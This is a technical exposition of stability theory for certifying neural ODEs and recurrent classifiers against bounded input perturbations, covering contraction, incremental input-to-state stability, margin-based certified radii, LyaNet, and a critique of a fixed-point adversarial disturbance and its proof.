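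Lyapunov stability of an equilibrium guarantees that solutions stay near it if they start near enough, but it does not specify how near. Both −1 and 1 are stable in this sense, but only solutions that start from positive values converge to 1, and the definition does not identify 0 as the boundary.

Linearising along a trajectory has a similar limitation. Along the solution that rests at 1, the Jacobian equals −2 at all times, which describes only infinitesimally small deviations. For two states x and y, the exact factor in the deviation equation is

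A = 1 − (x² + xy + y²).

With x = 1, this becomes −y(1 + y). It is −0.75 at y = 0.5, so the gap shrinks, and +0.25 at y = −0.5, so the gap grows. At y = −1 it is zero, and the gap stays at 2. A proof therefore has to control the Jacobian at points between the trajectories as well as along them.

Even convergence from every initial condition may not bound the deviation. *A sufficient condition for 2-contraction of a feedback interconnection* (2024) concerns systems in which small areas shrink, although some lengths may grow. If such a system does not depend explicitly on time, every bounded solution approaches the set of equilibria. The paper calls the system "globally multistable", as this set may contain several points. The state is guaranteed to settle, but not at a particular equilibrium. Similarly, every solution of x' = x − x³ settles at −1, 0 or 1, and an arbitrarily small change near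 0 determines which.

### Solutions with different inputs

Contraction compares solutions that share an input, whereas an attack gives the perturbed trajectory a different one. Incremental input-to-state stability covers both differences:

‖x₁(t) − x₂(t)‖ ≤ β(‖x₁(0) − x₂(0)‖, t) + γ(sup ‖u₁ − u₂‖).

The function β grows with the initial distance and decays to zero over time, while γ is zero when the inputs agree and grows with the largest difference between them. Plain input-to-state stability is weaker because it bounds the size of each state in terms of the size of its own input, so two solutions can both stay bounded without approaching each other.

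Marino, Pacchierotti and Robuffo Giordano (2023), in *Input State Stability of Gated Graph Neural Networks*, derive conditions for both plain and incremental stability in a recurrent network for groups of robots. The network uses gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that scale its memory and its input. It is stable in the plain sense if the product of the largest possible memory gate, the norm of the state weights and the norm of the graph matrix is below 1. The incremental condition adds two terms, because the gates can differ between the two trajectories being compared. Both results assume inputs between −1 and 1. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, list both properties among the guarantees available for recurrent models.

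Zhang, Tu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Robust Stability Certificates can be Sample-Efficient*, use an exponential version. They compare a nominal trajectory x' = f(x) with a perturbed one y' = f(y) + w(t), and require

‖x(t) − y(t)‖ ≤ β exp(−ρt) ‖x(0) − y(0)‖ + γ ∫₀ᵗ exp(−ρ(t − s)) ‖w(s)‖ ds,

where β, ρ and γ are now positive constants. The disturbance w may depend on what the two trajectories have done so far, so the inequality also covers an attacker who adapts.

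If both trajectories start together, the first term is zero. If also ‖w‖ ≤ ε at all times, the integral is at most ε(1 − exp(−ρt))/ρ. The deviation therefore never exceeds

γε/ρ.

In discrete time, ρ is the factor by which old deviations shrink at each step, and summing a geometric series gives γε/(1 − ρ).

Here ε limits what the attacker adds to the state's rate of change, not the change to the input. With γ = 1, ρ = c and ε = bd, the formula gives the ceiling bd/c from the previous section.

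The fixed limit on w is essential. Zhang and colleagues consider x' = −ρx with an attacker who may add εx, so the disturbance grows with the state. The perturbed equation is y' = −(ρ − ε)y, whose solutions diverge when ε exceeds ρ. A limit on the change to each pixel or sample rules this out if the sensitivity to the input is bounded.

### Stability without an input is not enough

Zhang and colleagues also prove that contraction implies their inequality when the metric depends on the state. If the squared length of a small displacement in this metric is always between a and b times its ordinary squared length, then β = γ = √(b/a), and ρ is the contraction rate in the metric. Allowing the metric to vary makes the method more flexible, but has a drawback when the nominal input changes.

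Duvall and Sontag (2024), in *Global exponential stability or contraction of an unforced system...*, analyse the scalar system

x' = −x + (x/2) sin(x²) + u.

Without an input, every solution decays to zero at least as fast as exp(−t/2). Duvall and Sontag give a metric in which the system contracts at rate 1/2, with a = 4/9 and b = 4. With these values, the lemma of Zhang and colleagues gives β = γ = 3, so a disturbance of at most ε never moves the state by more than 6ε, whatever the initial condition.

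The bound does not hold around every nominal input. Under a constant input of 1.41, the state can rest at about 2.81. If an attacker lowers the input to 1.39, that resting point disappears and the state falls to about 1.67. The disturbance of 0.02 moves the state by 1.14, nearly ten times the 0.12 that the bound would allow around a zero input. Zhang and colleagues' definition permits this because their nominal trajectory has no input.

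Duvall and Sontag's main example is a two-dimensional version in which the state also rotates. They apply a periodic input that keeps one trajectory on a circle of radius 2.79. A second trajectory under the same input starts 0.1 closer to the centre and moves away from the circle.

They prove more generally that for any metric that varies with the state, some constant additive input destroys contraction in that metric. A varying metric can still work if the inputs are bounded. No additive input can destroy contraction in a fixed norm, because adding u to the equation does not change the Jacobian.

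In a recurrent network, however, the input is inside the tanh and changes the Jacobian, so a fixed norm alone is not enough. Davydov and Bullo therefore require contraction at rate c for every input, and a limit ℓ on the sensitivity to the input at every state. The bound from the previous section, with ℓ as the input gain, then holds whichever input is the clean one. The neuron with tanh(3h + x) does not meet the contraction requirement because its contraction at x = 5 does not extend to x = 0.

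### Vrabel's criterion

Vrabel (2022), in *A novel criterion for global incremental stability of dynamical systems*, studies x' = f(x, t) + δ(t) under two assumptions. The first, A1, is that some norm and some continuous function α(t) satisfy

μ(J(x, t)) ≤ −α(t) ≤ −α₀ < 0

for every state x and every time t. Any two solutions then approach each other at least as fast as exp(−α₀t). The second, A2, is that ‖f(0, t) + δ(t)‖/α(t) tends to zero. Together, the assumptions imply that all solutions converge to the origin, even if the origin is not an equilibrium.

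In the proof of the first result, Vrabel subtracts one solution's equation from the other's, and the disturbance δ(t) cancels because it is the same in both. The result shows that different initial conditions lead to the same behaviour under a given disturbance, but it does not compare an undisturbed trajectory with a disturbed one. In that comparison, δ remains in the equation, and A1 gives an upper bound of ε/α₀ when ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

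Vrabel presents the criterion as an extension of Demidovich's classical condition, which uses norms that come from an inner product. The first result is the contraction theorem with V equal to the whole space, because f(x, t) + δ(t) is a time-dependent vector field with the same Jacobian as f, but Aminzare and Sontag had already stated that theorem for any norm. The convergence to the origin under A2 is new.

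Vrabel concludes that the origin can attract all solutions despite an unbounded disturbance. He says this contradicts a standard textbook, according to which one can expect at best a small final error. His example is a two-dimensional system with damping α(t) = 0.5 + t³ and disturbance (5 sin²t, t). The solutions converge to the origin because the damping grows much faster than the disturbance. At t = 10, α is about 1,000, while the disturbance is at most about 11 in size. When Vrabel raises the second component of the disturbance to 4t³, the solutions converge to (0, 4) instead.

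A trained network with fixed weights has no such growing damping, because its matrix measure is at least −‖J‖ and the Jacobian J of a tanh network is bounded. A2 can then hold only if the total forcing at the origin, f(0, t) + δ(t), decays to zero. For example, under a constant nonzero input u, the solutions of x' = −x + u converge to u rather than zero.

Vrabel also offers a weaker form of A1, in which α(t) may approach zero as long as its integral is infinite. All solutions still converge to one another, but the guarantee against disturbances is lost. In x' = −x/(1 + t) + δ(t), for example, the gap between any two solutions under the same disturbance shrinks in proportion to 1/(1 + t). But if two trajectories have the same start and only one is subject to a constant disturbance of 0.05, the gap between them is 0.025 × ((1 + t) − 1/(1 + t)), which reaches about 2.5 at t = 100 and grows without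 limit.

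## From a bounded deviation to an unchanged label

A bound on the deviation protects the label if no deviation within the bound lets another class overtake the predicted one. With a linear readout, the score of class i is wᵢ·h + βᵢ, where wᵢ is a list of weights and βᵢ a constant. Suppose that the clean trajectory ends at h and the network predicts class y. Its lead over another class j is

mⱼ = (w_y − wⱼ)·h + β_y − βⱼ,

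and the smallest of these leads is the margin. If the perturbed trajectory ends at h + e, the lead changes by (w_y − wⱼ)·e. By Hölder's inequality, this change is at most sⱼ‖e‖, where the sensitivity sⱼ depends on the norm that measures e:

- Infinity-norm: sⱼ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of w_y − wⱼ.
- 2-norm: sⱼ is the Euclidean length of w_y − wⱼ.
- 1-norm: sⱼ is the largest absolute value of any entry of w_y − wⱼ.

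If E is an upper bound on ‖e‖ at readout, the label cannot change as long as sⱼE < mⱼ for every class j other than y.

In the two-component tanh network, a disturbance of at most 0.05 produces a deviation of at most 0.1 in the infinity-norm. Give this network two classes whose readout weights differ by (2, −1). The sensitivity is 2 + 1 = 3, so a deviation of 0.1 moves the score difference by at most 0.3. A margin of 0.6 leaves room for any deviation below 0.2. Since the deviation bound is twice the disturbance, the certified radius is 0.1. The other norms give different radii for the same margin:

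| Norm | Deviation bound per unit of disturbance | Readout sensitivity | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-norm | 3.75 | 2 | 0.080 |
| 2-norm | 1.93 | 2.24 | 0.139 |
| Infinity-norm | 2 | 3 | 0.100 |

Each row is a valid proof, so one can use the largest radius, 0.139, though even that is cautious. When the clean input is zero and the network is at rest, the whole margin comes from the constants βᵢ. A disturbance of −0.26, held long enough, then changes the label, so the true radius lies between 0.139 and 0.26. The infinity-norm proof must cover a deviation of (−0.1, 0.1), where both components reduce the predicted class's margin. But a constant disturbance moves both components in the same direction, so their effects on the score difference partly cancel.

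With more than two classes, the runner-up may not be the class that needs the smallest deviation to catch the winner. Suppose a third class trails the winner by 1.0, but its weights differ from the winner's by (6, 4). Its sensitivity is 10, so a deviation of 0.1 could close the gap, whereas closing the runner-up's gap would take 0.2.

In the example, a deviation of (0.4, 0.8) leaves the score difference unchanged, but the smaller deviation (−0.21, 0.21) reverses its sign. Wang and Ruan (2022) note this possibility in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers via Cauchy Problem*, but their main theorem ranks two networks only by the norms of their Jacobians, and its proof compares only bounds on the final deviation. This ranking can be wrong when the networks have different margins. For example, one classifier might keep its state fixed and have a threshold of 0.9, while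 another follows x' = x and has a threshold of 0. The first has the smaller Jacobian, but from a starting state of 1 it tolerates a shift of only 0.1, while the second tolerates a shift of 1.

If one knows only a Lipschitz constant L from the input to the whole list of scores, the certificate is coarser. Brau and colleagues give the radius m/(2^(1/q) L) for a p-norm, where m is the margin and 1/p + 1/q = 1. The divisor is √2 L in the 2-norm and 2L in the infinity-norm. The formula m/(2L) of Ehrhardt and colleagues is also valid in the 2-norm, but it assumes that the winning score can fall by L‖δ‖ while the runner-up's rises by L‖δ‖, which is impossible in that norm. If the two classes in the example have weights (2, 0) and (0, 1), the 2-norm radius is 0.078 with the divisor 2L, 0.110 with √2 L, and 0.139 with the norm of the weight difference.

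A large margin is little evidence of robustness unless we also know how quickly the margin can change with the input. Brau and colleagues plot the margin of a standard 56-layer residual network around one photograph. It falls from 10.2 to zero within a distance of about 0.07, while a network with Lipschitz constant 1 has a certified radius of about 0.24 at the same image.

### Contraction shrinks the classes too

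When the input sets the initial state of a contractive system, disturbances of that state matter less and less over time. *Robust Classification using Contractive Hamiltonian Neural ODEs* (Zakwan, Xu and Ferrari-Trecate, 2022) concludes from this that contractivity can mitigate the effect of a disturbed input, but that conclusion does not follow.

Suppose a system follows x' = −x for 5 units of time, and the sign of x then determines the label. Two classes centred at −1 and 1 start 2 apart and end 2e⁻⁵, or about 0.013, apart. A disturbance of 0.1 to x(0) shrinks to about 0.0007, so the separation is 20 times the disturbance at both the start and the end. The disturbance changes the label only if it moves x(0) across zero, as would be the case without any dynamics.

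The margin argument gives the same answer. With scores x and −x, an input of 1 ends with a margin of 2e⁻⁵, the sensitivity is 2, and the deviation is e⁻⁵ times the disturbance, so the certified radius is 1. It stays 1 for any running time. A contractive neural ODE does have a Lipschitz constant below 1 between its input and its final state, as Purohit and Zakwan and colleagues (2025) both note, but in this example multiplying the readout weights by e⁵ restores the original scores and sensitivity.

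The position of the decision boundary in the input space determines robustness, and dynamics help only if they move it away from the data. The distance they can move it is limited, because the certified radii of two inputs with different labels cannot add up to more than the distance between those inputs. A known limit on sensitivity can still help during training. If the readout weights are also limited, a network can reach a large margin only by spreading the change of label over a larger distance in the input. But the training loss has to reward that margin. Brau and colleagues warn that a network with Lipschitz constant 1, trained without regard to margins, gives correct certificates that are close to zero.

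A contracting system that runs long enough erases the differences between its inputs. Under x' = 1 − x, every solution converges to 1, and two states that start 2 apart become identical in 64-bit arithmetic after about 40 units of time. A classifier built on this system is perfectly robust because it gives every input the same label. Strong contraction can also stop a network from learning. Ehrhardt and colleagues show a 12-layer network whose layers shrink differences so much that the training signal vanishes, and the network reaches only 51% test accuracy when separating two groups of points.

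### Keeping the classes apart, and the cost

Stopping at a finite time preserves some separation, but the amount a proof can guarantee may be small. In the tanh network without a disturbed input, the bounds allow a gap to shrink as fast as e⁻ᵗ and as slowly as e^(−0.5t). If the class separation shrinks at the fast rate and the disturbance at the slow one, the ratio of separation to disturbance falls by a factor of 12 in 5 units of time. Eventual convergence is also too weak a requirement when the stopping time is finite. Zakwan and colleagues (2025) point out that solutions that eventually converge can be arbitrarily far apart at readout. Guglielmi and colleagues likewise ask for contraction along all trajectories, because asymptotic stability does not guarantee that the deviation falls steadily.

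Another option is not to require contraction everywhere. Purohit prefers local contractivity because global contractivity can significantly limit what a neural ODE can express. Zakwan and colleagues regularise training to keep trajectories from either diverging or converging to the same point, but accept that some loss of expressive power may be unavoidable.

*Dynamical systems' based neural networks* (2022) alternates contractive and expansive flows. If the first contracts distances at rate μ for a time t and the second stretches them at a rate of up to L for a time t̄, the pair does not increase distances as long as Lt̄ ≤ μt. With orthogonal weights and an activation whose slope is 1/2 or 1, the expansive flow may run for half as long as the contractive one. If each flow is approximated by a single Euler step, a contractive step of 0.5 permits an expansive step of only 0.155 rather than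 0.25, although splitting each step in two relaxes this limit. With the expansive flow included, the proof gives only a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 for the pair, so an earlier deviation is no longer guaranteed to shrink.

A running or constant input keeps supplying the information that contraction removes. Under x' = −x + u, the classes u = −1 and u = 1 settle 2 apart, and a lasting disturbance of 0.1 moves the state by 0.1. The classes stay apart for any length of time, but the ratio of their separation to the disturbance's effect is still 20. With a time-varying input, contraction also removes information from early inputs. The discrete tanh network at least halves an old deviation at every step. If two sequences of 100 inputs differ only in their first entry, by 1, their final states therefore differ by at most 0.5⁹⁹, or about 10⁻³⁰, which is too small for any practical readout to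 classify the sequences by that entry.

A system with several attractors can keep the classes apart indefinitely. Under x' = x − x³, starting states of −0.2 and 0.2 end about 2 apart after 5 units of time. A disturbance that lowers 0.2 to 0.1 shrinks to about 0.002, so the ratio of separation to disturbance becomes much larger. But a disturbance that moves the start from 0.01 to −0.01 grows to about 1.7. If the sign of the final state determines the label, an input x(0) still tolerates a disturbance of exactly |x(0)|, the same as under x' = −x. The attractors add a large margin at the output, which protects the label from rounding errors and from small disturbances that arrive later. However, no single contraction rate covers the whole space, and a certificate has to establish how far each input lies from the boundary between attractors.

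### Convergence to the correct class

One alternative, used in *LyaNet* (Jimenez Rodriguez, Ames and Yue, 2022), is to compare each trajectory with the correct answer rather than with another trajectory. The state η starts at φ(x) and follows η' = f(η, x, t) until t = 1. The model is data-controlled, meaning that f depends on the input x, so for a given input all states can move towards the right class without merging the classes.

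Let V(η) be the cross-entropy loss at state η, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the readout gives to the true class. (For the proof, Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues subtract a tiny constant and cut the loss off at zero, so that it can reach zero at a finite state.) Training penalises violations of

dV/dt ≤ −κV,

where κ > 0 is a chosen rate. Wherever this condition holds, the loss falls at least as fast as exp(−κt).

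Now suppose that an attacker changes each pixel by at most ε. This changes f, and so raises dV/dt by at most Lε, where L is the sensitivity of V to the state times the sensitivity of f to the input. The perturbed loss obeys dV/dt ≤ −κV + Lε, the same inequality as the deviation in a contracting system, with V in place of ‖e‖. At t = 1 this gives

V(η(1)) ≤ e^(−κ) V(η(0)) + (Lε/κ)(1 − e^(−κ)).

A loss below log 2 means that the true class has more than half of the probability, so no other class can match it. Let ℓ be an upper bound on e^(−κ) V(η(0)). The theorem then guarantees the correct label if

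ℓ < log 2 − (Lε/κ)(1 − e^(−κ)).

For example, ℓ = 0.1, κ = 2 and L = 10 allow a change of up to about 0.137 in every pixel. The guarantee needs three conditions for each example separately:

1. The network classifies the clean input correctly.
2. The decay condition holds for that input and its true label, at every state that the perturbed trajectory might visit.
3. The discounted starting loss, e^(−κ) V(η(0)), is at most ℓ.

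The third condition is stricter than a low final loss on the clean input. If the readout starts by giving ten classes equal probability, the starting loss is log 10, about 2.3, and κ must exceed 1.2 for the theorem to allow any disturbance. With 100 classes, κ must exceed 1.9. The proof also uses the clean starting loss for the perturbed run, which is valid in the trained models because every trajectory starts at η = 0. If φ depended on the input, the bound would need an extra term for the shift in the starting loss.

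The second condition is the hardest to establish. Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues prove that it holds for every training example if the training penalty reaches exactly zero. They leave approximate minimisation and generalisation to new inputs for future work, so each test image needs its own check. One of their training methods penalises violations at randomly sampled states. Although 500 samples were enough for training with a 100-dimensional state, sampling does not prove that the condition holds between the samples. Their other method, which follows discretised trajectories, did not improve robustness under attack, possibly because the coarse steps break the continuous condition.

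Luo, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *FxTS-Net*, warn that if training enforces such a condition only along clean trajectories, a small disturbance may push the state outside the region where it was enforced. They therefore also sample trajectories with disturbed features. Their theorem replaces exponential decay with convergence by a fixed time, and bounds the distance between the perturbed output and the target output. If the target is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others, an error below 1/2 in every entry is enough to keep the label correct.

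### Gaps between the state bound and the label

If the network that extracts features from the image before the ODE can stretch a disturbance by up to a factor of K, a certified radius r for the features becomes r/K for the pixels. Luo and colleagues include such a factor in their constant because their extractor is ResNet-18, a residual network with 18 layers. Bounding K tightly is difficult. Multiplying the layers' constants gives a valid bound, but if each of the 18 layers could double a distance, that bound would be 262,144. A constant measured in the 2-norm also needs a conversion factor, about 55 for a colour image with 32 × 32 pixels, before it can be used in a theorem about changes per pixel.

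Underestimating the constant is worse than using a loose bound, because it makes the certificate false. Brau and colleagues note that the power method, a common way to compute the largest stretch factor of a matrix, approaches it from below, so stopping early inflates the radius. They also report that Tobler and colleagues found exploitable flaws in a published certification program. In one demonstration, the program certified 98.42% of the MNIST test images as robust at a radius of 1.58, although adversarial examples existed within that radius.

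The numerical solver adds its own error. Wang and Ruan give a bound for Euler's method that grows exponentially with the running time, and they report that their theory fails for very shallow transformers, where the steps are coarse. If the solver's error is at most 0.01 in each of the two runs, the computed states can be up to 0.02 further apart than the exact ones. In the infinity-norm example, this lowers the certified radius from 0.1 to 0.09. One can instead prove the bound directly for the discrete steps. In *Dynamical systems' based neural networks*, a contractive layer x − hPᵀσ(Px + p), whose activation σ has slopes between 0 and 1, does not increase 2-norm distances if h ≤ 2/‖P‖². Solvers whose step sizes depend on the input need a further argument, because the clean and perturbed runs may use different steps.

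The argument fails if the readout's sensitivity is not finite, even if the state barely moves. For example, if a readout divides the state by its length before scoring it, a deviation of just over 0.01 can reverse the direction of a state of length 0.01, and so change the label. Brau and colleagues describe the same problem in layer normalisation, whose amplification grows without limit as the variation among its inputs vanishes. They also note that attention layers have no global Lipschitz constant, but Wang and Ruan prove that vision transformers have a Lipschitz constant on images, because pixel values lie between 0 and 1. Bounding the reachable states can make the argument hold for a readout in the same way, provided that the readout's sensitivity stays finite throughout the bounded region.

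The certificate also covers only the disturbances its assumptions allow. A harmless-looking sideways shift of one pixel can change a pixel at a sharp edge from black to white, far beyond a limit of 0.1 per pixel. Inserting a word into a text shifts every later item in the sequence, so a limit on the change at each position describes the edit poorly. For text, Brau and colleagues describe certificates that count edits instead.

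Finally, the certified label may be wrong. LyaNet's theorem rules this out through its first condition, but the function V depends on the true label, which is unknown when the classifier is in use. If the same inequalities hold with the predicted label in its place, the theorem proves that the prediction is stable, but not that it is correct.

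## A global bound on an equation that generates disturbances

Deka and colleagues use the deviation equation e' = A e + B δ to construct a disturbance that drives the clean and perturbed trajectories apart. One such disturbance is enough for an attack, but a certificate has to cover every disturbance. They released the theory as a preprint in 2020 and published it in *IEEE Transactions on Control Systems Technology* in 2022. One of the theorems gives a bound that holds "globally", from any initial condition, but it limits the gap between a computed disturbance and the one the attacker wants to follow, not how far the classifier's state moves.

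### The fixed-point disturbance

Measure the deviation in the 2-norm, as throughout this section unless another norm is named. Its squared length changes at the rate

½ d/dt ‖e‖² = eᵀA e + (Bᵀe)ᵀδ.

The attacker controls δ directly, and so acts on the second term. If B did not depend on δ, the most effective disturbance of a given length would point along Bᵀe. But B averages the network's sensitivity between the clean and the disturbed input, so it changes with δ. Deka and colleagues therefore look for a disturbance that is consistent with its own B:

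δ = αB(t, e, δ)ᵀe,

where the constant α > 0 sets the strength of the attack. With this choice the second term equals α‖Bᵀe‖², which is never negative.

The unknown δ appears on both sides of the equation, so there might be no solution, or several. If f has bounded second derivatives with respect to the input, a small enough α makes the right-hand side, Φ(δ), ½-Lipschitz, meaning that a change in δ changes Φ(δ) by at most half as much. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, the equation then has exactly one solution at each instant. Applying Φ repeatedly to any starting guess at least halves the error each time, so ten applications reduce it by a factor of at least 1,024.

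For the tanh network h' = −h + tanh(Uh + Wx), any α up to 0.65/‖W‖² is safe. The second derivative of tanh never exceeds 0.77 in size, no component of e exceeds 2, and the averaging in B contributes a factor of ½, so the Lipschitz constant of Φ is at most 0.77α‖W‖². No such α exists for a network with ReLU activations, which output zero for negative arguments and leave positive ones unchanged. If a neuron's argument is just below zero, a tiny change in δ can switch the neuron on, and B can then change arbitrarily fast.

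As α tends to zero, so does δ, and B approaches the sensitivity at the clean input. The fixed-point disturbance then points in the direction of (∂f/∂x)ᵀe, evaluated at the perturbed state and the clean input. Deka and colleagues use this direction in a simpler gradient attack. The fixed-point version corrects the direction for the size of the disturbance.

A single neuron shows when the attack works. Take h' = tanh(0.5h + x) − h with a clean input of zero, so that the clean state rests at 0 and e is simply the perturbed state. Since |e| stays below 1 here, any α up to about 1.3 is safe. Near zero the fixed point is about αe, and the deviation obeys

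e' ≈ (α − 0.5) e.

With α = 1, a small deviation grows until e is about 0.68 and δ is about 0.49. With α = 0.4, the deviation and the disturbance both fade to zero.

The attack also requires an initial separation between the trajectories. When e = 0, the unique fixed point is δ = 0 for any α, so two trajectories that start together stay together under the fixed-point disturbance unless something else separates them.

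### The disturbance equation and Theorem 2

Computing the fixed point at every instant takes many evaluations of B, each of which requires an integral of derivatives. Deka and colleagues replace this calculation with a differential equation,

ε δ' = αB(t, e, δ)ᵀe − δ,

where ε is a small positive constant. (In earlier sections ε limited the size of a disturbance, but here it only sets a speed.) The right-hand side is Φ(δ) − δ, so δ moves towards Φ(δ) at a speed proportional to 1/ε, while the network's state moves at its ordinary speed.

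Control theorists call a system like this singularly perturbed. Setting ε to zero removes the derivative and turns the differential equation for δ back into the algebraic equation for the fixed point. Tikhonov, Levinson and Vasil'eva developed the early theory, and Kokotović and Sannuti brought it into control engineering in the late 1960s. The usual method is to hold the slow variables fixed, show that the fast variable converges, and then show that it stays close to its fixed point when the slow variables change.

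Let δ̄(t, e) be the fixed point for the current time and deviation. The tracking error is y(t) = δ(t) − δ̄(t, e(t)), and y₀ is its initial value. By Theorem 2, there are positive constants k₁, k₂ and k₃ such that

‖y(t)‖ ≤ k₁ exp(−k₂t/ε) ‖y₀‖ + k₃ε for all t > 0,

The bound holds "globally", whatever the value of y₀. The initial error disappears within a time of order ε, and the remaining error is of order ε because the fixed point keeps moving. As a corollary, for any positive time T and any tolerance, a small enough ε keeps the tracking error within that tolerance after T.

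### A limit on the initial error in the proof

The preprint's proof begins by freezing t and e and measuring time in units of ε, so that τ = t/ε. The tracking error then obeys dy/dτ = Φ(δ̄ + y) − Φ(δ̄) − y. The difference between the two values of Φ is at most ½‖y‖ in size, so V = ½‖y‖² satisfies

dV/dτ ≤ −‖y‖² + ½‖y‖² = −V.

With everything else frozen, the error therefore decays at least as fast as exp(−τ/2), from any start.

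Deka and colleagues then let t and e vary again, using a textbook lemma on slowly varying systems. The lemma gives a new Lyapunov function V(t, e, y) that lies between c₁‖y‖² and c₂‖y‖² and decreases at a rate of at least c₃‖y‖² in the frozen system. The lemma also limits how much V can change when t or e changes. If ε is small enough, half of the decrease remains to counter the motion of the target. Integrating the resulting inequality gives the bound in the theorem, with k₁ = √(c₂/c₁) and k₂ = c₃/(4c₂).

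The last line of the proof then adds a condition that the theorem lacks, ‖y₀‖ ≤ √(c₁/c₂). Since c₁ is at most c₂, this condition excludes every initial tracking error above 1, and possibly much smaller ones. Such limits usually arise when a Lyapunov function has the required properties only near zero. Here, an initial error within the limit gives V ≤ c₁, which implies ‖y‖ ≤ 1, so the condition would suit a function that has those properties only inside a ball of radius 1. The preprint therefore states a global theorem but gives only a local proof. The proof also requires ε to be below a threshold that the theorem does not mention.

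### A direct proof of the global bound

The original function ½‖y‖² is enough without the lemma. Suppose that Φ is ½-Lipschitz in δ at every time and deviation that the system visits, and that the fixed point δ̄(t, e(t)) moves at a speed of at most M. Subtracting the motion of the fixed point from the disturbance equation gives

y' = (1/ε)[Φ(δ̄ + y) − Φ(δ̄) − y] − dδ̄/dt.

The bracket reduces ‖y‖ at a rate of at least ‖y‖/(2ε), and the motion of the target increases it at a rate of at most M. Integrating, as for a contracting network with a disturbance, yields

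‖y(t)‖ ≤ exp(−t/(2ε)) ‖y₀‖ + 2εM.

This proves the global claim for every y₀ and every ε > 0, with k₁ = 1, k₂ = ½ and k₃ = 2M. M is at most 1 for the neuron with α = 1 and two trajectories that start together. If ε = 0.01 and the disturbance starts at 0.5, the tracking error is then below 0.024 by t = 0.1.

The ½-Lipschitz assumption has to hold for every δ because the initial disturbance may be far from the fixed point. Bounded second derivatives and a bounded deviation are sufficient if α is small, and tanh networks have both. An attacker can also limit the disturbance's size by replacing Φ(δ) with the nearest point in the permitted set. The map stays ½-Lipschitz because moving two points to their nearest points in a convex set never increases the 2-norm distance between them. The same proof then applies to the clipped equation and its fixed point.

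The speed limit M is harder to satisfy. Differentiating δ̄ = Φ(δ̄) shows that the fixed point moves at most twice as fast as Φ would change with δ held fixed. That change comes from the motion of the clean state, the deviation and the clean input, so M is finite only if all three have bounded speed. A tanh network bounds the speed of its own states, however large the disturbance. But when a network reads an image row by row, the clean input jumps, and the target can jump with it. The tracking error then restarts from a new value. If the jumps are 10ε apart, the bound on the old error shrinks by a factor of about 148 before the next jump.

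In a real recurrent network ε cannot be arbitrarily small compared with a time step. One Euler step of length ε turns the disturbance equation into δ(k+1) = Φ(δ(k)), which is a single round of the fixed-point iteration. If the attacker performs one round per network step and the fixed point moves by at most D between steps, then

‖y(k+1)‖ ≤ ½‖y(k)‖ + D,

and the tracking error settles at 2D or less. To reduce it further, the attacker has to run more rounds between steps, which gives up some of the saving in computation.

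### Why the disturbances need not merge

Theorem 2 holds whether the attack succeeds or fails. In the neuron with α = 0.4, the deviation and the fixed point both decay to zero, and the disturbance follows them. With α = 1, the disturbance follows a growing target instead. The tracking error becomes small in both cases, although the state returns to 0 when α = 0.4 and moves to 0.68 when α = 1. The bound contains neither the deviation nor the margin, so it cannot determine whether a label changes.

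The theorem also does not imply that disturbances from different starting values converge to each other. Each starting value produces its own deviation, which has its own fixed point. For example, consider two runs of the neuron with α = 1 and ε = 0.01, both beginning with the network at rest. The disturbance starts at 0.5 in one run and −0.5 in the other.

| Time | Gap between the two disturbances |
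|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.016 |
| 5 | 0.11 |
| Limit | 0.98 |

At first both targets lie near zero, and the disturbances almost merge. But the initial pushes have left deviations of about 0.005 in opposite directions, and the attack amplifies them. One run ends with a disturbance of 0.49 and a state of 0.68, and the other ends with the same values negated. Both tracking errors tend to zero. Anyone who compared the disturbances only around t = 1 would wrongly conclude that the starting value did not matter.

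On a fixed time interval, the gap between the two runs shrinks with ε because the pushes that separate them become shorter. Grönwall's inequality bounds the gap after the initial adjustment by a multiple of ε, but that multiple can grow exponentially with the length of the interval.

If e and δ are both zero, every term in the two equations vanishes, so zero deviation with zero disturbance is always a solution. If the combined system were globally contracting, all solutions would merge with this one, and the disturbance would die out. An attack can therefore have a lasting effect from some starting values only if the combined system is not globally contracting.

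### Theorem 1: when the deviation must grow

Deka and colleagues treat the deviation itself in Theorems 1 and 3. With the exact fixed-point disturbance, the deviation equation becomes

e' = (A + αBBᵀ) e.

By Theorem 1, if μ(−A) < 0, then for any clean input to a network with a fixed initial state, some disturbance makes the perturbed trajectory move steadily away from the clean one. In the 2-norm, μ(−A) < 0 means that eᵀA e is positive for every nonzero e, so the network amplifies deviations in all directions even without an attack. The attack adds α‖Bᵀe‖², which can only increase this growth.

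This step depends on the norm. In the 2-norm, the matrix measure of −BBᵀ is never positive, so the attack cannot undo the growth that A causes. In the infinity-norm, the measure can be positive. For example, if B = (1, 2)ᵀ, then −BBᵀ has rows (−1, −2) and (−2, −4), and its infinity-norm measure is +1. The proof in the infinity-norm therefore needs more than a negative measure of −A.

The theorem also needs an initial separation, which the attacker can create with any brief disturbance that moves the state.

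Since the states of a tanh network are bounded, their deviation cannot grow at a fixed exponential rate forever. The condition μ(−A) < 0 can therefore hold with a fixed safety margin only for a limited time. In the neuron h' = tanh(3h + x) − h with the clean state and input at zero,

A = tanh(3e)/e − 1.

This is about 2 near e = 0, falls as the deviation grows, and reaches zero at about 0.995. The network pushes the perturbed state away from zero when the deviation is smaller than that and pulls it back when the deviation is larger. If the clean state rests at 0.995, A is about −0.97 for small deviations, and Theorem 1 does not apply to those deviations.

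Even steady growth may be too slow to change a label. A deviation that starts at 0.0001 and grows exponentially at a rate of 0.1 reaches only 0.00027 after 10 units of time. It may also grow in a direction that leaves the class scores almost unchanged. Theorem 1 gives a condition for a particular kind of fragility in the state, but the state must still cross the decision boundary before readout for the input to be misclassified.

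Failing the condition proves nothing about robustness. If A is a diagonal matrix with entries 5 and −1, then μ(−A) = 1 and the theorem does not apply, yet a deviation in the first component grows as exp(5t). The possible signs lead to different conclusions:

| 2-norm condition, at all times and deviations | Effect of A on deviations | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| μ(A) ≤ −c for some c > 0 | Shrinks them in every direction | Limited disturbances cause limited deviations |
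| μ(−A) < 0 | Stretches them in every direction | Under the fixed-point disturbance, any nonzero deviation grows |
| Neither | May shrink some and stretch others | Neither test settles the matter |

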